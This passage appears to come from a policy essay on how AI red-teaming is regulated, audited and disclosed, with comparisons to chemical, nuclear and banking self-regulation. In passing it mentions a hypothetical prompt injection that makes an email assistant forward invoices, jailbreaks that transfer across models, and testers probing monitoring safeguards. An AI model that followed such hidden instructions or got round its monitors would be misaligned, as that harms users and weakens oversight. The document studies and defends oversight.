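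Under the Act, developers get a presumption of compliance by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. An ISO document wouldn't give them that presumption by itself. The European bodies often adopt ISO texts, so Part 7 could become a harmonised standard, but that would take a second process after ISO's.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to do so. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. SB 53 doesn't prescribe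 any test, so a developer that accurately described weak red-teaming could comply.

A clause in SB 53 gives voluntary documents more weight by requiring a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A finished Part 7 would be one such international standard, and a company that ignored it would have to explain why in public. California's attorney general and, eventually, a judge will have to decide whether a brief from the Frontier Model Forum counts as industry consensus.

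Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It also gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | Who must test | Who checks | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
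| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers, by methods they choose and describe | The attorney general; outside evaluators are optional | The framework, and a summary of risk assessments at release | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, by methods they choose and describe | A new state office and the attorney general | The framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
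| White House Accord | Six signatories | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nothing specified | None |

For a developer with €20 billion in annual sales, the maximum European fine is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum. In the American states, the threat of embarrassment or a lawsuit therefore probably matters more than the fine.

Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond disclosure by requiring annual audits from 2028. Without an agreed standard for red teaming, the obvious benchmark is the company's own published policy. An auditor could then confirm that the company did what it promised without assessing whether it promised enough. Part 7 could be published by 2028, but guidance written mostly as "should" would still leave auditors a lot of discretion.

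Two California bills concern AI auditors and certifiers. AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would let people report misconduct by them. SB 813, as introduced the same year, would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, and would give certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm. This defence would be a strong incentive to seek certification. It would also make the certifiers' view of adequate testing worth a great deal of money, and some certifiers might compete for clients by being lenient.

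These duties fall mainly on the few companies that train the largest models. They usually don't cover a firm that sells an email assistant built on another company's model, even though prompt injection is mostly that firm's problem. Such a firm is likely to face requirements in a customer's contract long before it faces an inspection.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. The agreement is one page long, and Trump called the approach "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*).

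The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry during training and use, and prevent the models from hacking into systems. An internal team will make sure the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. A committee of independent board members will receive reports from both and see that the company fixes the problems.

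On paper, the third layer is more demanding than SB 53, which lets a company go without outside review as long as it discloses this. But the Accord does little to make the audit results meaningful to anyone outside the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company can presumably pick its own auditor and agree the scope, the reports go to its own board, and it can leave without penalty. Two signatories could therefore pass audits of very different difficulty.

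The Accord's signatories promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Forum has had that job since 2023, and four of the six signatories already belong to it. Models from the other two, Nvidia and xAI, did badly in outside tests, so these companies probably have more to learn from the meetings than most. Officials have until around the start of February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which gives the government an early chance to say whether self-policing is enough.

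### Standardise now, or wait?

The argument for setting a standard early is that developers' tests are already too inconsistent for customers to compare. Buyers could ask developers to meet a standard, and auditors could check whether they had. A safety team would also have a stronger case for delaying a launch if it could cite a requirement instead of just asking for more time. Anthropic asked for government-backed technical standards as early as 2024, when its own published methods were among the best available.

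Delay also has a downside, because the laws are coming into force and courts and regulators will have to decide what "state of the art" adversarial testing means whether or not SC 42 has finished. If it hasn't, they will probably look at what the largest developers do, and those companies' practices will become the standard without a vote.

The strongest evidence for delaying a formal standard comes from the tests. If a standard in late 2024 had made the attacks then in circulation the official test for agents, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have looked fairly safe, but CAISI's new attacks showed that it wasn't. Formal standards change slowly, and a developer that has paid to comply with one has a reason to resist revising it. Part 8 could start going out of date before it is published, because its proposal concentrates on systems that exchange text, while the most alarming failures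 of 2026 came from agents that take actions.

NIST thinks the field is moving too fast for technical detail. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) describes the security of agents as "still nascent" and says agents are hard to evaluate, but argues that this reinforces the need for rigorous guidance. The two positions are compatible as long as "guidance" means advice that its issuer can withdraw the next year, but they conflict when a legislature copies the advice into law.

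Critics also worry that incumbents will write rules to suit themselves. Unlike Google, a start-up can't afford to send specialists to SC 42 meetings for years without any immediate return. A large company might favour elaborate documentation that its rivals would struggle to produce, or tests that its own products already pass. It might also push for vague rules. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, told CAISI that it wanted a "collaborative, iterative approach" aligned with existing frameworks, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. That is sensible advice, but a company that wanted no new obligations would ask for the same thing.

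The suspicion that companies shape standards to their advantage rests on their incentives, and there is so far no good evidence that any company has done so with Part 7 or Part 8. Voting by country makes it harder for one firm to do this, though firms supply many of the experts. The Accord's meetings are more vulnerable because only the companies whose conduct is at issue can vote. NIST's zero drafts are a partial remedy because anyone can comment by email, which a small company can do in an afternoon. NIST admits that it is trying both to move quickly and to hear from a wider range of contributors, and that these aims conflict.

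Standards bodies could resolve much of the dispute by treating reporting formats, attacks and pass marks differently. Reporting formats change slowly, so a committee could safely settle now which fields a case study should include. Attacks change every month, so they belong in a catalogue like MITRE's. A standard can require testers to use a current catalogue and to try attacks of their own, without listing any attacks itself. Pass marks are the hardest part because nobody yet knows enough to set them for most risks.

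Legislators must then choose whether a law cites a particular edition of a standard or whatever edition is current. If it cites a particular edition, companies must follow that edition until the legislature amends the law, however outdated it becomes. If it cites the current edition, the national bodies in SC 42 can change companies' legal duties by voting, without the approval of any elected body. A fixed edition would do little harm for a reporting format, but a fixed list of jailbreaks would be out of date before the first inspection.

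## How far companies keep voluntary promises, and how outsiders check

Until those laws and standards mature, most red teaming depends on promises that courts can't enforce. The most prominent date from July 2023, when seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first commitment on the list was red teaming, and there are now three years of evidence on whether a public promise changes how companies test.

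### What the companies promised

Companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* agreed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". They would draw on independent experts for each major release that the document covers. Where relevant, they would also pay significant attention to harm to society, such as discrimination, and to whether a model could help someone make a biological, chemical or radiological weapon, help with cyber attacks, act through other systems and tools, or copy itself.

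The companies also promised to publish their red-teaming procedures and, under the sixth commitment, the results of the adversarial testing they used to judge whether a model was fit for release. They intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and the commitments remained in place after Biden's executive order was revoked in 2025.

The document covers only models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so a company could release a cheaper, weaker model to millions of people without testing it. It also sets no minimum amount of testing, so even a very brief exercise could arguably count.

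### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one from documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the full team settled the rest. The researchers blame many of the disagreements on the commitments' vague wording, and the companies' own staff can't have found it easy to judge compliance either.

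In the published results, Wang and colleagues put OpenAI first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%) and Apple last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. Companies did much worse on red teaming, averaging 35% in their longer preprint. Three of the questions covered red teaming: seven companies earned the point for red-teaming their own models and eight for bringing in outsiders, but only two for testing every risk area named in the commitment.

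| Red-teaming points | Companies |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 2 of 3 | Google, Meta, Nvidia |
| 1 of 3 | Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 0 of 3 | Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce |

Microsoft earned only one point, although its red team had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. The questions about models covered each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, and companies got no credit for the amount of testing they did. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which company has the best red team.

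### When a company publishes nothing

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate document. The company may have skipped the test, or run it without reporting it. Adobe, for example, reports that it red-teams Firefly, its image generator, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Amazon got the point for reporting that its staff test its models by hand, though Adobe's testers may have worked just as hard. Amazon did not get the point for coverage, because the researchers found no evidence that it tests whether a model can copy itself or what it can do with tools.

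Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say the companies promised to publish information only under the sixth commitment, so a company might have kept its other promises in private. This caveat does not fully apply to red teaming, because the first commitment also includes a promise to disclose red-teaming procedures. A company that tested a model within the document's scope and published nothing therefore broke part of that commitment.

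The scores can also be too generous. OpenAI got full marks for red teaming. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks from their evidence. This is fair to the companies, since each one controls its own score, but a rushed test can then score as high as a thorough one.

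Vague wording caused similar trouble with the fourth commitment, to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. In the Transformer article, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models, and that Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's excluded jailbreaks. A few months later, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks for this commitment. The companies may have widened their schemes in the meantime, but Stein-Perlman had also said the promise was so loose that a scheme excluding many model problems arguably complied with it.

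Companies tend to be even more generous when they assess themselves. Meta said it had met its commitment to share information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce counted a reward scheme for finding flaws but didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Anthropic does better, with a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. The page doesn't prove that Anthropic did what it claims, but it gives sceptics specific claims to check, and any company could make a similar page in about a week.

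### Did the promise change anything?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against roughly 40% for the other ten companies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method. Amazon earned two of its points for information sharing just by belonging to the Forum. Two points out of 30 are worth about seven percentage points, so membership alone could explain around a fifth of the gap. The rest might be a sign that sharing practices through the Forum works.

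The commitments also fit the Forum's members best. Wang and colleagues observe that the White House asked much the same of every signatory, including some that mostly don't develop models. Inflection, which scored 37%, is a slightly better comparison because it was among the first seven companies to sign, and the other six are now Forum members. One company isn't enough to separate the Forum's influence from differences in money, staff and business.

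Anthropic and OpenAI, the only companies with full marks for red teaming, were already doing it in 2022, before they promised to. Anthropic had published its collection of crowdworkers' attacks, and OpenAI had recruited outside experts to test GPT-4. Their scores show that they kept the promise, but not that it changed what they did. Evidence of a change would have to come from companies that started red-teaming after they signed, and Wang and colleagues had no earlier scores to compare. They recommend that companies report on their progress six months after making a commitment, partly to show what the companies would not otherwise have done.

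### Scorecards that track change

Repeated scorecards can at least show whether companies change over time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers published in October 2023 and again in May 2024, has 100 indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model's capabilities and risks, and its use in society. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the index. The index measures openness, so a developer can gain points by describing a weak test clearly.

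The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge quality as well. For the fourth edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Six indicators concern testing. Three cover the company's own tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tries to draw those capabilities out, and its controlled trials of whether a model helps people cause harm. The other three cover testing by outsiders before release, outside review of the company's own tests, and rewards for reporting flaws. The experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

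Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for testing. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D−, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. Even the top three companies lost marks because no company had run a controlled trial of harm on the flagship model under review, and almost none had let an independent body check its evaluations.

After the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta's overall grade rose from a D to a D+ and its rank from sixth to fourth, while xAI's grade fell from a D to an F and its rank from fourth to seventh. OpenAI's grade slipped from a C+ to a C. These changes don't necessarily mean that a company's red teaming got better or worse, because the institute had also added two indicators, on real-world incidents and military work, and recruited a new expert.

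There is little sign that the grades caused the improvements. Meta ran more internal and external tests and published a fuller safety framework, but it had also changed its leadership, and legal deadlines in the EU and the United States were approaching. Four other companies published or updated frameworks in the same period. xAI received the same kind of publicity as Meta and did worse. As in earlier editions, the experts complained that companies rarely set numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

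Scorecards may influence companies more slowly, through other people such as campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an older index that ranks technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, among others, and found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy material. This is evidence that campaigners find scores useful, but it doesn't establish whether the scores change companies' conduct.

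The institute's survey has had a more direct effect by getting companies to disclose facts that customers would otherwise have struggled to find. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part for the first time in the December edition. Five also answered in 2026, although xAI dropped out. Google DeepMind, for example, disclosed that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, which the model card had not mentioned.

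The Future of Life Institute campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, so it is not a neutral examiner. In its index, the grade for information sharing depends partly on whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Neither affects the grade for testing, which is therefore more useful here than the overall ranking. The institute also admits that it can't verify what companies tell it.

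### What companies gain and lose by publishing

In Wang and colleagues' scoring, all 16 companies reported what their models can do, which the researchers attribute to market forces, and all except Apple listed forbidden uses. Only two documented red teaming in all the promised areas. Companies have less commercial reason to publish a model's failures than its abilities, because a list of failures mostly gives customers reasons to hesitate.

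Publishing failures can still earn a company a reputation for candour, which may help it win cautious customers, such as hospitals and banks, and recruit researchers who care about safety. Staff can also punish secrecy by talking to journalists, as OpenAI's whistleblower did. But outsiders mostly can't tell careful testing from careless testing, so a company that tests carefully for months may get little extra credit while its competitors launch first.

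The risk of lawsuits gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep red-teaming reports short. In one case against OpenAI, the family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide, alleges that the company removed safeguards over time. Plaintiffs' lawyers in a case like this would want any report showing that testers had warned of the danger. However, a record of a problem that the company found and fixed could help its defence.

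The risk of helping attackers only partly explains why companies publish so little about their red-teaming. Anthropic and OpenAI have both named the broad areas they test, and companies that won't do the same are probably more worried about cost, competitors or embarrassment.

### Anthropic weakens its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an unconditional pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, and would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

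The reason is that a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors, and the public gains little if a less careful developer builds the same thing a few months later. Anthropic took a similar position in June, when it endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, its endorsement applied only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time, on terms they could verify.

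One of the institute's experts thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges, though the index doesn't show that they were following Anthropic. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

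If two companies each promise to pause only when the other does, both can keep their word without ever pausing. They can avoid this only if each can see what the other is doing. But an unconditional pledge isn't worth much if the company would abandon it as soon as it became expensive. Anthropic's revised policy may simply be a more honest account of what the company would have done anyway.

Anthropic paused some of its testing and training this summer, which is more than the revision might suggest it would do. But OpenAI had just taken a similar step, so the pause doesn't show what Anthropic would do if it had to stop alone.

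The loss of the pledge matters to red teams because the pledge settled in advance what would happen after a bad result. Without it, testers who find a serious danger have to persuade executives to accept a delay just when a delay costs the most. Because the policy was public, anyone could compare the new version with the old one. Outsiders can't do this for four of the nine companies in the index, which have no published framework.

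### Outside testers and their terms

If companies can lower their own standards and judge their own compliance, third-party assessment is an obvious remedy. The Frontier Model Forum published a technical report on such assessments in August 2025, so the largest developers evidently take the idea seriously. The value of an assessment depends on its terms, which vary widely.

| Outside check | Who pays | Access | Who may publish | Carried out so far |
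|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers working with developers | Often the developer | OpenAI and Meta have provided models without refusal training; Google DeepMind switched off relevant filters | Usually the tester after the company's review, or the company in its own summary | Tests of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models |
| CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute | Governments | Early and final versions of GPT-5.5 | Some findings stay private | Cyber, biological and chemical tests of GPT-5.5 |
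| Independent researchers | The researchers, unless they earn a reward | Usually the public product | The researchers, at some legal risk | Varies by company |
| Embedded evaluators | Not established | Not established | Not established | Pledges made in September 2026 |

Most of these details come from the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. OpenAI listed six organisations that help validate its findings on major risks. It said it had no financial ties to three of them (CAISI, the AI Security Institute and METR) but did not say this about the others. It gives all its outside assessors free use of its models for their tests, which it doesn't regard as a financial incentive. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says that the payment never depends on their conclusions. That rules out the most direct financial pressure, but testers who hope for another contract still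 have a reason to soften their criticism.

The same few testers work for several developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all list Apollo Research as a tester, and OpenAI and Meta also list Irregular, whose misconfiguration Meta blamed for its incident this summer. This overlap could help customers, because results from one tester are much easier to compare than results from three. But a tester can publish a comparison only if all its clients agree. There are also too few testers to meet demand. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, partly because it lacked capacity.

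Outside testers often get better access than ordinary customers. Testers of OpenAI's models could use a version without refusal training and, if they needed to, read its reasoning. The AI Security Institute also received prototype safeguards and details of the monitoring system, which made it easier to find weaknesses. Testers are more limited by time. Two companies reported that the longest continuous access they gave any tester was more than two weeks, and neither chose the option for more than three weeks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also capped the number of requests, although at a higher level than for customers, and these caps can make it harder to find attacks that work only once in several hundred attempts.

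Control over publication is the weakest part of these arrangements. Outside testers can publish what they learn from an OpenAI model once it is on the market, but they need the company's approval to publish pre-launch results. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards, as does Google DeepMind for its model cards. Anthropic lets testers publish after a review in which it may remove material. METR partly addressed the problem when it published work that OpenAI had reviewed, by stating that the review had not led it to change its conclusions or tone.

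### Government testing agreements

Government testers don't depend on fees from the developers they test. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, test their models directly. Of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored on their voluntary commitments, only these two earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

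Under these agreements, CAISI and the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards before its release. But OpenAI says that some evaluators, sometimes including the two governments, prefer to keep their full findings private. This is reasonable for tests of weapons knowledge, but it leaves customers and rival developers relying on the company's summary. The agreements are also voluntary, so they cover only the developers that choose to take part.

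### Researchers without an invitation

Many people who find flaws in AI products have no agreement with the developer. Suppose a researcher suspects that a hidden instruction could make an email assistant forward a customer's invoices. To prove it, the researcher has to carry out the same attack a criminal would, at least on a test account. The company may be grateful, or it may close the account and consult its lawyers.

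Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI companies' rules on outside testing were unclear and uneven, and that fear of legal action discouraged people from reporting flaws. They proposed a safe harbour, a company's promise not to punish people who test its products in good faith. Wang and colleagues' scores for 16 companies fit this complaint. The companies averaged 34% on encouraging outside reports, and eight scored zero. The low scores surprised the researchers, because a reward scheme attracts more reports when people know about it.

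In 2024, Meta's reward scheme excluded jailbreaks and help with misuse, but the Future of Life Institute now credits it with covering catastrophic risks. Rewards alone won't solve the legal problem, because researchers need to know before they start that their work is allowed.

Reporting an attack to one company may not be enough. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too. A researcher who finds such an attack and tells only Anthropic leaves the other developers' customers exposed. A shared channel that passed reports to every affected developer would help, especially since the Forum's private exchange is open only to its members.

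### Evaluators inside the company

Testing before release can't catch everything, even when outside testers get generous terms. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after staff had begun using it widely inside the company. A test tied to a product launch might also have missed the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release that model.

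Embedded evaluators could fill that gap by working inside the company while it develops and uses its models. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the company committed to hosting such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Both promises are less than a month old, so it's too early to judge whether the companies have kept them. The closest precedents are METR's investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies arranged these only after their models had caused incidents.

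An evaluator who works alongside the developers for a year may become predictable, as Ren and colleagues' internal testers did, and may also get to know the developers well enough to find it harder to write a damaging report about them. Replacing some of the evaluators every few months would help, though each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.

The evaluators will need access to internal models as well as those about to go on sale, and funding that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. They also need the right to publish their conclusions even if the company objects, except for details that would help an attacker. These terms would be safer in a contract than in a company policy. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause by rewriting its own document, but it couldn't change a contract without the evaluators' consent.

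## What voluntary safety programmes achieved in other industries

AI companies have been making public safety promises for about three years, too short a time to show whether they last. The American chemical industry has run a voluntary programme called Responsible Care since the late 1980s, and economists have compared its members' pollution with that of other firms. American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. In finance, the Bank of England has run CBEST, a red-teaming scheme for banks and other important firms, since 2014, and the European Union has a similar framework called TIBER-EU.

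| | What members share | Who inspects | What follows a bad result | What outsiders can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Codes of practice, workshops and advice | The company itself, with optional visits from the mid-1990s | Offers of help and pressure from other members | Toxic emissions and accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | The same | Outside auditors | The company has to put its management system right to get a certificate | The same |
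| INPO | Operating experience and good practice | Teams that include staff from other plants | A poor private rating, dearer insurance, possibly a visit from the regulator | Safety records, but with no non-members to compare |
| CBEST and TIBER-EU | Anonymised findings | Outside testers, under a regulator's eye | A repair plan that the regulator follows up | Common weaknesses, but no firm's own results |

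### The chemical industry's promise

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people who didn't live near a plant didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the accidents of careless ones. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

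*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to reduce waste and releases but not by how much. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or just by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

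The association did gradually increase the pressure on its members. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, only a hired consultant knew at first how each company was doing. In 1996, the board decided to give the names of lagging companies to one of its committees, and some of those companies reportedly resigned. In 2000, it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. Companies could also invite a team of industry managers and outsiders to verify their systems. The team checked, for example, whether a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked.

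Members had also promised to make their environmental and safety policies public. In 1992, the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, rang 192 member facilities and asked each one nine questions about those policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58% responded and that 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. When the group tried again in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the information the programme required.

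### Did members clean up faster?

People had good reasons to expect Responsible Care to work without penalties. Chief executives might be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, managers might come to care more about pollution, and companies could use the association's many workshops to learn cheaper ways to cut it. The hopes for published red-teaming practice rest on much the same reasons.

King and Lenox set these against two familiar problems. In adverse selection, the companies with the most to hide are the keenest to join, because membership makes them look like everyone else. In moral hazard, a company that has joined stops trying, because it already has the benefit. Membership also offered companies some protection after an accident, because they could point to the programme as evidence that they had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent.

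King and Lenox could test these predictions because US law has required factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals since 1987, whether or not they belong to any programme. They used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and line of business in that year.

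Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members in 1990, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But companies that polluted more than expected were also more likely to be members, as adverse selection predicts. King and Lenox note that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully, and so looked dirtier than they were.

After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. The gap was modest, at about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' annual improvement. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That method relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did.

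The contrast is clearer in total emissions. After the programme started, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about two. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members were getting cleaner too, but little faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps because campaigners turned to the companies outside it.

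### The problem that companies choose to join

A company that improved slowly may have joined because its pollution was unusually hard to cut, in which case its poor record is weak evidence of the programme's effect. Companies that were about to clean up anyway could also have joined to get the credit, which would make the programme look more effective than it was.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to get round this by using the fact that companies join Responsible Care as a whole, while each plant pollutes separately. Suppose local politicians force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey has then changed the Louisiana plant's membership without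 directly changing its pollution. Economists call such an outside influence an instrumental variable, and with enough of them they can estimate how membership itself affects pollution.

The method assumes that Dow doesn't apply what it learns in New Jersey to Louisiana. That is a strong assumption about a company with a central engineering staff, although Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested it statistically and also used other instruments.

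The published version of *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing between three and four years of progress. The early version, which covered fewer plants, found increases of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some of its calculations. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that members reduced their pollution more than non-members on average.

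### Fewer accidents, for a while

Responsible Care seems to have done much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that smaller reduction would have saved $180 million a year.

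The same companies apparently prevented accidents but failed to cut pollution under the same weak programme. A likely reason is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and stops its production, while its pollution mostly harms its neighbours. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that plants follow safety rules out of self-interest. If so, companies will use shared advice when it helps them avoid their own losses, even if nobody inspects them.

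The advantage didn't last. Li and colleagues found no significant effect of membership on accidents between 1995 and 2010. Either the programme had helped only in its early years or the rest of the industry had caught up. The second explanation would support shared practice, which is meant to spread good habits to everyone, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

### What outside auditors added

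Critics had long blamed the programme's weak results on the lack of independent checks. From 2005, members had to hire accredited auditors to inspect their headquarters and plants, and to renew their certificates every three years. Researchers could then compare how members' and non-members' records changed after 2005.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average. Li and colleagues studied accidents at 1,460 facilities and also found no significant effect, including on fatal accidents. Both studies could have missed small benefits, but neither found the large improvement that critics of self-assessment might have expected.

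The auditors' task probably explains much of this. They certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and checking progress. An earlier draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), points out that the standard didn't set a level of emissions. A plant could therefore be certified and still pollute heavily. Government rules had also expanded, from covering 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 to 75% by 2002, so much of what the auditors looked for was already compulsory.

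Certification has a better record elsewhere. The 2013 draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones. This counts against the explanation about paperwork, because ISO 14001 also certifies management systems and was the model for Responsible Care's certificate. One difference is that facilities usually seek ISO 14001 themselves, whereas the chemical association imposed certification on all its members at once. Managers who want a certificate may make more use of the system behind it.

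King has been more optimistic about industry self-regulation. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that impartial evaluation also appears necessary. He adds that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The certification studies suggest that the programme gained little from adopting one of his remedies. An AI company could easily gain as little if it hires an auditor only to confirm that it has a red-teaming process. To learn whether the process works, the auditor would have to attack the product, or at least rerun some of the company's attacks.

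### Nuclear operators as one another's hostages

After Three Mile Island, every American nuclear operator knew that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. For this reason, Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*.

INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. They know how a control room should run and can spot bad habits that an auditor with a checklist would miss. INPO then gives the plant a rating, which it keeps from the public but shares with the industry's chief executives. The operators' mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account, so a badly run plant can cost its owner money before anything goes wrong.

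The threat of action by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, supports INPO's programme. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Commission, which made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees described the Commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely had to involve it, but operators knew that ignoring INPO's inspectors could lead to regulatory action. Private ratings can work under these conditions because the people who see them have the power to act.

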